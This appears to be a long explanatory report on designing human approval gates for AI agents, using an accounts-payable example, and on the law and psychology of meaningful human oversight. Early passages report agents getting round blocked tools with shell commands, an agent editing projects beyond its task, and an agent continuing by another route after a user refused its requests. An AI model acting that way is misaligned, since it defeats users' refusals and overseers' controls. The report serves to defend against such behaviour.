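The gate also has to cover every route to the same result. In 77 of the 290 reports, an agent could get around a restriction on its built-in tools by running a shell command, such as one that displayed a file the file-reading tool was blocked from opening. An accounts-payable agent that can't pay a new account might still be able to issue it a refund or add it to a monthly batch. A list of forbidden commands will probably miss some routes, so it is safer to block any transfer of money to an unapproved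 account, whatever the agent calls the transaction.

Zhong and colleagues apply this principle to files with YoloFS, software that sits between an agent and the computer's storage. It holds all the agent's changes in a separate area, where the agent can inspect and undo them. The user then sees which files the agent has added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to keep the changes. The agent can't make that decision itself. Nobody can undo a password leak, so YoloFS asks the user for permission before the agent reads sensitive files, whichever command the agent uses.

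In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, they mistook the changes for part of the task, but YoloFS still held them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less. A company can handle payments similarly by having the agent prepare the whole payment run and the approver release it, since a payment is easy to stop before the money leaves the bank.

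### What an approval covers

An approval should apply only to the action that the approver saw. When she approves the 48,000-euro payment, the system should store the payee, account number, amount, currency and date. Immediately before releasing the payment, it should check that these details still match. If any differ, it should stop and ask her again. Hossain and colleagues' gate works this way, tying each approval to the details that the person reviewed.

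The details stored with an approval have to include everything that determines the action's effect. An approval to "pay Hansen's invoice" should include the account number, because someone may edit the supplier's record before the payment run. Similarly, a developer's approval of a script should cover its contents if the agent can edit the script before running it.

Asking for approval again after every trivial change would soon produce more requests than the approver can read carefully. The company could decide in advance that a payment doesn't need a new approval if the only change is a lower amount, for instance after a supplier discount. For other changes, the new request should highlight what is different, so that she doesn't overlook a new account number on a payment she remembers approving.

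An approval should also work only once. Suppose the connection to the bank fails after the payment has gone through but before the bank confirms it. If the agent tries again with the same approval, the company pays 48,000 euros twice. To prevent this, the payment system should mark the approval as used at the first attempt and check with the bank before allowing another.

An unused approval should expire, because the facts behind it may change. If the supplier discovers on Friday that someone has broken into its email, the approver should recheck a payment she accepted on Wednesday. The company could make approvals expire after the next payment run and let her withdraw them sooner.

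Some products offer approvals that are much broader than the action on the screen. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt included an option to stop asking about the editing command, which can also rewrite other files. In accounts payable, a similar button might read "don't ask again for this supplier". One click would let every later payment to that supplier go out without another prompt, even if the supplier's bank account changed. Any broader permission should have its own limits on the account, the total amount and the number of days.

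#### When the gate itself fails

The software behind the gate will sometimes crash, lose its connection or lack the information it needs. If it lets payments through when it fails, an attacker can get a payment through by making it fail. Yan's proxy asks the user when no rule applies, or when the software that classifies actions fails to respond or gives an invalid or uncertain answer. Hossain and colleagues' gate goes further and blocks an action if the evidence is incomplete.

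They tested their gate on two AI agents, with 120 attack runs for each. The gate reduced the number of runs in which the agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also caused each agent to complete four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. When some of the records were missing, the share of harmless runs completed fell to 76.7%, so a company that wants its gate to refuse by default also needs complete records.

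In a separate test, the same software wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions and couldn't judge another two. At those rates, it would stop about 17 or 18 legitimate payments a day out of 300 proposals. It would be better to send these to the approver with the missing evidence marked, as Hossain and colleagues suggest for the unclear cases, than to block them silently. If she settles each with a $5 phone call, the calls would cost nearly $90 a day, compared with expected losses of $600 a day with no gate.

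Refusing by default doesn't help when the software is confident but wrong. The classifier in Yan's proxy agreed with human reviewers on the main type of action for 90% of 100 previously unseen tools, but it could still apply the wrong rule to some of the rest without human approval.

### Permission, intention and refusal

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something nobody asked for. One developer told Salerno and colleagues about giving an agent access to a whole workspace and asking it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too. In the survey, 67% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. This is self-reported behaviour, and 34% also admitted that they had become less careful with requests over time.

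A company can narrow the gap by giving the agent permissions that match the task. An agent paying 40 invoices needs permission to pay those 40 into the accounts on file, but not access to the supplier list. The gate should also compare each action with the original instruction, including anything the user forbade. When Hossain and colleagues removed this comparison, their software had to rely on general warnings about sensitive actions. It detected 30 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless actions.

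A refusal can be as ambiguous as a permission. Another developer refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking but kept working by another route, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Often an agent should look for another way, for instance when it can finish a job without the file it asked for. But a single "deny" button doesn't distinguish between refusing one step ("don't read my password file") and refusing a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

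Suppose the approver refuses the payment to the fraudster's account. The agent might next propose to change the supplier's bank details to that account and then pay the invoice into "the account on file". Both requests differ from the one she refused, so a second approver might accept them. Her screen should offer at least two kinds of refusal. "Not this payment" would suit a duplicate invoice. "Nothing to this account" would make the payment system block the account for every supplier and every type of transaction until a person lifts the block. If the system only passed her refusal to the agent as a message, the agent could lose or ignore it, as agents did with users' instructions.

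The approver may also want to tell the agent what to do instead. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the user attach comments or changes. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first experiment also asked for this option, which would bring the gate closer to blended decision making.

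Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since people may click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry. This is a problem for Yan's proposed software, which detects repeated approvals and offers to make them permanent. If an approver has accepted 50 payments to a supplier without reading them, the software would turn her inattention into a rule. The company could still use the pattern to suggest a rule, but it should show her what the rule would allow and ask when she isn't trying to clear a queue.

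## Choosing approvers and giving them time and authority

An approver who accepts 50 payments without reading them may be careless, but her employer may also have left her little choice by sending her too many or making it too unpleasant to refuse. A company decides much of this when it appoints the approver and sets the terms of her job.

### What an approver needs in order to refuse

To refuse the 48,000-euro payment, the approver has to know enough about suppliers and invoices to see that something is wrong. She needs time to look, and access to evidence that the agent didn't supply, such as the signed contract. Her refusal has to stop the payment, so that an impatient sales manager can't release it afterwards. And she mustn't be penalised for refusing if the payment turns out to be genuine.

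Few approvers start with the knowledge, time and authority they need. A finance director can stop any payment but may never have dealt with the supplier and may have only five minutes between meetings. A clerk who has paid that supplier for ten years may have no right to block anything. Giving the clerk that right is probably easier than teaching the director about the suppliers.

In a 2024 paper on human oversight, Sterz and colleagues describe similar conditions: the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. Mitchell and colleagues draw on that work to recommend that nobody oversee an agent if they benefit from having its output approved. The buyer who ordered the goods would be a poor approver, then, because she wants the supplier to be paid.

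An approver's intentions also depend on the consequences she expects for herself. At the costs used earlier, the company wants her to refuse an ordinary payment if the chance of harm is above about 1 in 400. Suppose she gets an angry phone call for every payment she wrongly refuses and a reprimand for every fraud she misses, and she minds a reprimand 20 times as much as a call. If she thinks only of herself, she will refuse only when the chance of harm is above 1 in 21. She would then approve payments to newly changed accounts, even though in the earlier example one in 50 of them was fraudulent and the expected loss on each was $960.

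### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, an American health insurer, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to review bills for certain tests and treatments. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the software proposes a denial and one of Cigna's doctors signs it. A doctor who rejected the proposal would be approving payment of the claim.

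In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, they would have taken her more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, so she could not have reviewed that many carefully.

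Cigna told the reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer rebuttal, Cigna described PxDx as a simple sorting tool for about 50 low-cost procedures, used after patients had received treatment. It said the software automatically paid 94% of the claims it reviewed, that providers could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that its doctors had no incentive to deny claims.

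The 94% shows that the process mostly pays people. It is consistent with the 1.2 seconds because the doctors' reviews concern the other 6%. Neither figure shows how many of the denials were wrong, and appeals wouldn't either, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient who did appeal was himself a doctor, and it took seven months before an outside reviewer found that his $350 blood test had been necessary.

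A congressional committee and the US Department of Labor both opened inquiries, and patients sued. In March 2025, a federal judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the patients' claims for denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed three plaintiffs because Cigna said PxDx hadn't evaluated their claims. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using the process to decide whether services were medically necessary but denied that it was an "algorithm". The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had set the trial for November 2027.

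#### A reviewer who took longer

Cigna also has doctors review requests for more expensive care one at a time. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who did this work for more than 15 years and often found mistakes in the cases nurses prepared for her. One nurse had recommended refusing to pay for an ultrasound of a patient's neck as unnecessary, but both the injury and the scan involved the hip.

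Checking for such mistakes made Day slower than most of her colleagues. Cigna's monthly dashboard listed a "handle time" for each kind of case, such as four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Rucker and Armstrong could reproduce most doctors' scores with this formula:

score = (number of cases × handle time) ÷ time worked

A doctor scores 50% if she spends eight minutes on each case that is allotted four, however many mistakes she catches. Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk dismissal. She asked how the company measured quality and said nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions.

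Cigna disputes much of this account. It called Day a "disgruntled former employee" and said that handle times were averages, that it didn't tie pay to them and that it expected thorough reviews. But Day's boss wrote in a 2019 email that case volume was one factor in raises and bonuses. A reviewer who gets that email will reasonably conclude that checking the nurse's work thoroughly could lower her own pay.

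### Twenty seconds per target

Reports on military targeting describe even less scrutiny relative to the stakes. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that they said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

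The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to verify each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders can't inspect the system, so it is hard to establish how the reviews were done.

If the officers' account is right, more time would not have helped unless they had also changed what they checked. Confirming that the target was a man would reveal that the software had mistakenly picked a woman, but not that it had picked the wrong man.

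A US targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off on up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, the military's targeting software, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the time per target from two minutes to as little as 45 seconds. This is one officer's estimate, and it doesn't show whether his decisions got worse, since the software may have saved him time on finding and copying information.

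### When refusing takes more work

An approver with enough time may still avoid refusing if refusing takes much more effort than approving. Britain's Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend what officials should do next in immigration cases. The Guardian reported in November 2024, based on training manuals obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials had to tick boxes and write an explanation to reject a recommendation. To accept one, they clicked a button and confirmed that other records were up to date.

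The government replied that a person remained responsible for every decision. That can be true even if the criticism is right that the person has a reason to agree with the recommendation. But the manuals don't show how many bad recommendations officials accepted.

In accounts payable, the rested approver refuses about 25 of the 300 proposals each day. If she has to spend a minute explaining each refusal, that adds about 25 minutes to the 81 she spends reviewing. She could avoid most of the added time by approving whatever she isn't sure about.

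Cigna's critics describe the same imbalance. Day said nurses supplied the wording for a denial, so a doctor who agreed could paste it in and move on. Cigna responded that denials take longer than approvals because they require a deeper review and sometimes a call to the patient's doctor. Both accounts could be true if some doctors did the extra checks and others didn't.

Extra work doesn't always stop people from overruling software. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scored the risk to each child. If the score was high enough, staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation. A technical fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to overrule them. Their other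 information, including what the caller had told them, probably helped them notice that the score didn't fit.

The company could remove the imbalance and still keep its records. For ordinary payments, it could let the approver pick a reason for refusing from a short list. For changed accounts, it could require her to record what she checked whether she approves or refuses, so that approving is no longer quicker.

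### Adding a second approver

Many companies require two people to approve large payments. If each independently catches 45% of harmful payments, and either can block a payment, together they catch about 70%. But if both would miss the same harmful payments, they catch no more together than one of them would alone.

#### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank handled payments on a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them about $894 million of its own money, according to Midpage's case summary *In re Citibank* (2022).

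Judge Jesse Furman described how this happened in his February 2021 ruling. Citibank's software could make the interest payment only if staff entered it as a repayment of the whole loan and then diverted the principal to an internal account. They had to fill in three fields to divert it, but a contractor filled in only one. A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager gave the final approval, noting in an email that the principal was going to the internal account. All three believed that one field was enough.

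The second and third checks might have caught a slip by the first person, such as a mistyped account number, but they couldn't catch a misunderstanding that all three people shared. The software warned that money would leave the bank, but the warning didn't include the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning would have looked normal.

Citibank noticed the next day and got back about $385 million. Furman ruled that the remaining lenders could keep roughly $500 million, but an appeals court reversed his decision in September 2022. Citibank settled with the last ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five mistaken transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars that became public after 2014, so the case isn't isolated.

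#### Whether people try less when they share a check

People may also put less effort into a check when they know that someone else is doing it, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 people look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others saw boards that a robot had apparently inspected first, with the defects it had found already marked. People who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone. Both groups inspected a similar amount of each board and spent a similar time on it, so the people with the robot may have looked at the defects without paying attention.

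In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation didn't flag and to follow its wrong advice.

Hospitals often have a second nurse check a dose before the first gives it to a patient. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in an Australian hospital. The second nurse nearly always knew the first nurse's answer before checking it. Double checks required by hospital rules had no clear association with fewer errors. Optional double checks were associated with fewer errors, perhaps because nurses asked for help when they already had doubts.

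If sharing the work cuts each approver's detection rate from 45% to below about 26%, the pair will catch fewer harmful proposals than one person working alone. Even if both work as hard as they would alone, having a second approver read every proposal is a poor use of money. False refusals rise from 8.3% to about 16%, and the gate's net gain falls from 21 cents per proposal to about 6 cents. For the 30 riskiest proposals a day, of which 1 in 125 is harmful, a second approver adds about $3.30 per proposal to the net gain.

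#### Making the checks independent

Two approvers need different evidence, just as a person and an automatic reviewer do. When a supplier is to be paid, one approver could compare the account number with the contract while the other phones the supplier.

The second approver shouldn't see the first one's answer before giving her own. It would also help if the two had learned the job separately, because people with the same trainer may share misconceptions. Citibank's check might have worked if someone had calculated how much money should leave the bank and compared it with the amount the software was about to send. That person wouldn't have needed to know what the three fields did.

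### Holding approvers accountable

One response to careless approvals is to make people answer for them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students in a flight simulation. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than those who did not. Accountability can therefore reduce automation bias, but the effect depends on what people have to account for. Cigna's dashboard, by contrast, would have made its doctors answer mainly for how many cases they handled.

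However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Professionals may already feel accountable, so reminding them may add little. Pilots who already felt responsible for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may both feel more responsible and check more.

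The benefit of accountability may depend on how reliable the software is. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify enemies in a simulated combat task, using software that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable software made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

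Accountability can also have side effects. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, people who had to justify their strategy took longer and did worse at their own part of a task, though the AI systems they worked with did better. An accountable approver might refuse more harmless payments to protect herself. Wilkins notes in a thesis that there is little research on accountability when people work with automation, and none of these experiments lasted for months.

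In a 1999 review of research on accountability in general, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability improves people's thinking mainly when they know in advance that they will have to explain their decision-making to someone whose view they don't know. Simply punishing an approver after a fraud meets none of these conditions. It would be better for her manager to tell her beforehand that he will pick a few of the week's decisions, including harmless ones, and ask what she checked.

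### Blame for things the approver couldn't control

Holding someone accountable for harm is unfair, and probably useless, if they had no real chance to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

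One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Many early accounts blamed the operators, though the panel light was misleading.

Elish relies on case studies, so she shows that this can happen but not how often. Operators can also be partly at fault. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors didn't charge Uber.

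After a loss, the accounts-payable company should find out how many proposals the approver had to review that day, what her screen showed and whether she could have stopped the payment. If she had 16 seconds to review the payment and the account number was behind a link, disciplining her won't prevent the next fraud, because her successor will work under the same conditions.

### Measures a company can take

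Mitchell and colleagues recommend many ways to support overseers, such as breaks, rotation and regular work without the AI system. They point out that several of these don't rely on overseers noticing their own fatigue. They didn't test the measures, but older research supports some of them.

Occasionally doing a task by hand may improve an approver's attention straight away, as well as slowing any loss of skill. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people monitored an automated engine system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. Some took over the engine task by hand for ten minutes halfway through. After the automation resumed, they caught more of its failures than people who had monitored it throughout. The experiment lasted a few sessions, so it doesn't show how often an approver would need to work by hand over a year.

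*Breaks and rotation.* The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display, which Bainbridge cited, goes back to experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. People who watched a pointer for rare double jumps didn't get worse at spotting them if they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. European airports normally limit baggage screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image checking for similar reasons. An approver could alternate between the queue and other work, or swap with a colleague, though swapping is riskier if the colleague doesn't know the suppliers.

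The company can limit how many proposals one approver answers in a day, based on how many she can review well. The evidence for such a limit is indirect, such as the finding that doctors pay less attention to each alert as the number of alerts rises. The company also needs a rule that proposals over the limit wait or go to another approver rather than run unread.

Encouraging people to speak up may not be enough. Raemer and colleagues (2016) found that anaesthetists who had attended a workshop on challenging colleagues were no more likely than those who hadn't to speak up in a simulated operation where they had reason to object. A company should probably change the consequences of refusing instead. It could leave refusals out of the approver's productivity score, send suppliers' complaints to her manager and require a second person to sign before anyone overrides her.

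Her manager would also have to review some of her approvals. A refused payment produces a complaint within days, while a wrongly approved one may go unnoticed for months, so a manager who waits for complaints will mostly hear about her refusals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve whatever it measures. For example, if he counts how often she opens the contract, she can open it without reading it.

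## What the law accepts as a human decision

An approver who signs whatever the software proposes can cause her employer legal trouble as well as losses. Several laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, and courts and regulators now ask whether the person who approved a decision really made it.

Most of these laws don't apply to an ordinary invoice, because they protect individuals and most suppliers are companies. But suppose the accounts-payable agent suspects a freelance translator of fraud and proposes to block all payments to her. The company is her main client, so a mistake could leave her unable to pay her rent. The approver looks at the proposal for a few seconds and clicks "yes". The company's legal duties to the translator depend on whether that click makes the block a human decision.

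### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that this right is a ban and applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

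The ban has three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let them request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

An approver who acts before the translator's payments stop may keep the decision from being solely automated. A later review of her complaint is only a safeguard for an automated decision, and it doesn't make the block lawful if none of the exceptions applies.

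Article 22 doesn't define how much the approver has to do. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) cites guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities that require more than symbolic involvement, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A veto window would probably fail this test if nobody opened the announcement, because no person would have considered the block before it took effect.

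### When a score is already the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

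The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, so the dispute was mainly about whether a score could be a decision.

The EU Court of Justice held that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by leaving that step to the bank. The applicant would also be unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

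The judges used the near-automatic refusals to show that the score had a significant effect on the applicant. They never examined how carefully bank employees reviewed applications. It would be a mistake to infer a general rule that an approver who nearly always agrees with the software isn't deciding, because when harm is rare, even a careful approver agrees nearly every time.

It is also unclear how far the judgment applies when the software and the approver belong to the same company. The court was worried about a gap in protection between two organisations, each of which could say the other was responsible. The translator's client has both the agent's records and the approver's answer, so a court could look directly at what the approver did.

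### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had done that eight months earlier, in April 2023. Uber had permanently closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. Its software detected suspicious activity using dozens of rules, and two employees of a risk team then made the final decision, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case. Under Uber's internal rules, the employees had to consider facts besides the software's findings.

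In 2021, a lower court accepted that Uber's account closures involved human intervention. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. The appeal court disagreed in three of the four cases. Fountain Court Chambers, a group of barristers, quotes its finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber lost those three cases largely for lack of evidence. Two people had signed off, but Uber didn't explain how either had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

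The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account. The court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. An interview gives the reviewer a chance to learn something that wasn't in the software's data, but a company could hold one as a formality, so it doesn't show that the driver's answers could have changed the reviewer's mind.

In the translator's case, the company should be able to produce more than a log entry marked "approved". Helpful evidence would include a note of the approver's call to the translator, a list of the documents the approver opened and some earlier cases in which she rejected a proposed block.

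In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority gave Uber a much larger fine, €824.99 million, for suspending drivers automatically over suspected fraud or low ratings, and for closing some accounts permanently over low ratings. CNIL, the French regulator, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that human intervention was completely absent. Uber disputes this and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It has appealed, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). If no person was involved, the fine is little help in determining how much review is enough.

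#### What the person affected loses

Genuine human involvement can leave the person affected with fewer rights. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the Amsterdam court limited this right to decisions covered by Article 22. If the approver properly reviews the translator's case, the translator may lose the right to learn how the agent came to suspect her.

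Metikoš objects that software can play a crucial part in a decision even when a person makes the final call. He prefers the approach of Austria's regulator, which in 2020 upheld a request for this information even though the decision wasn't fully automated. The EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when he wrote, now includes a separate right to an explanation for decisions based on many high-risk systems. That right wouldn't help the translator unless the agent counted as high-risk.

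### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". In judging this, a company must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

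The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets out its test in *Meaningful human involvement*. A person must have real influence over the decision before it is applied, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. A "rubber stamp" isn't enough, and the ICO says it interpreted the old law the same way.

The new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, make a bigger change to how the law treats decisions that fail the test. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The company must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

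A British company therefore has less reason to appoint a nominal approver. In many cases it can admit that software made the decision and put its effort into a proper appeal. One careful review after the translator complains could help her more than a two-second approval beforehand, if the company restores her payments quickly.

The ICO gives more detailed guidance in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft it put out for consultation on 31 March 2026. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Companies may need the help, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

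In October 2026, the ICO also asked organisations how they manage the data protection risks of AI agents, and said it expects approval thresholds to be proportionate to what an agent can do with personal data. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO accepts that notices and approval steps during a task add "friction" but thinks they may be necessary. But if each step brings another prompt, approval fatigue could make human involvement less meaningful.

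### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about people, however simple the software that makes them. The AI Act regulates AI systems, and its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk ones so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some policing. An agent that only pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, and the credit-scoring category expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

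As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

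Legislation seldom names automation bias, and the duty attached to it is weak. Research on simple instructions suggests that an overseer can know all about the bias and still accept wrong advice. A provider that took this research seriously would change the display, for example by putting the evidence against a recommendation next to it.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Both may well make the same mistake if they compare the same blurred photographs. According to a recital, which explains the law but doesn't create duties, one of the two may be the system's operator, and automatic logs of the separate checks may be enough.

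The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the fields where someone is most likely to lose their liberty because of a false match.

None of this applies yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law passed in 2026, postponed the duties for listed uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* gives the same date. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

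The delay was partly because technical standards weren't ready. They matter because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. In a 2025 paper on automation bias in the Act, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the standards should draw on research into how people and AI systems work together. A standard that required only a warning about automation bias would be easy to meet and would probably achieve little.

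### Insurance, employment and weapons in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states have rules for particular decisions. A California law in force since January 2025 bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the recommendation of the patient's own doctor.

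This requirement is more specific than a demand for meaningful involvement because it lists what the reviewer must consider. A doctor who signed a batch of denials without opening the files, as former Cigna employees described, wouldn't meet it. But the law sets deadlines for decisions and no minimum review time, so a regulator would still need evidence of what the doctor had read.

California extended the idea to employment in September 2026, with a law against firing people on the decision of an AI system alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill the year before. If an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone, that bill would have required a person to review the software's output and gather other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file. Without a requirement like this, a ban on firing by AI "alone" is weak, because a manager could comply by signing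 the dismissal letter.

The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons is looser about when a person must act. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot, though people often read it that way. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The human judgment may come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to use the weapon.

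The directive is stricter about preparation. The military must test the weapons under realistic conditions, train the operators and make the controls easy to understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some operator-supervised defensive weapons are exempt, including ones that protect bases and ships from attacks too fast for people to handle. A veto is hardest to use in these situations, as the Patriot operators found.

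### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in a 2022 paper that policies calling for human oversight of them can do harm. He surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may overrule the software, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

His first objection is that people can't do what the policies expect. In the research he reviews, they often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and they also overrule it when it is right. Explanations and the freedom to disagree with the algorithm don't reliably solve either problem. His second objection, which follows from the first, is that if everyone believes a person will catch the errors, an agency can adopt software that would otherwise be too flawed to use. When something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision gets the blame rather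 than those who bought the system.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent proposes to block 100 freelancers in a year and is wrong about ten of them. The company would probably reject a system that cut off ten innocent people. It might accept the same system once an approver has to confirm each block. The process looks responsible, but if she catches only one of the ten mistakes, nine innocent people still lose their income.

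Green would put the burden of proof on agencies. Before an agency used an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify doing so at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Under most current rules, someone usually has to be harmed and complain before anyone examines whether the oversight was real.

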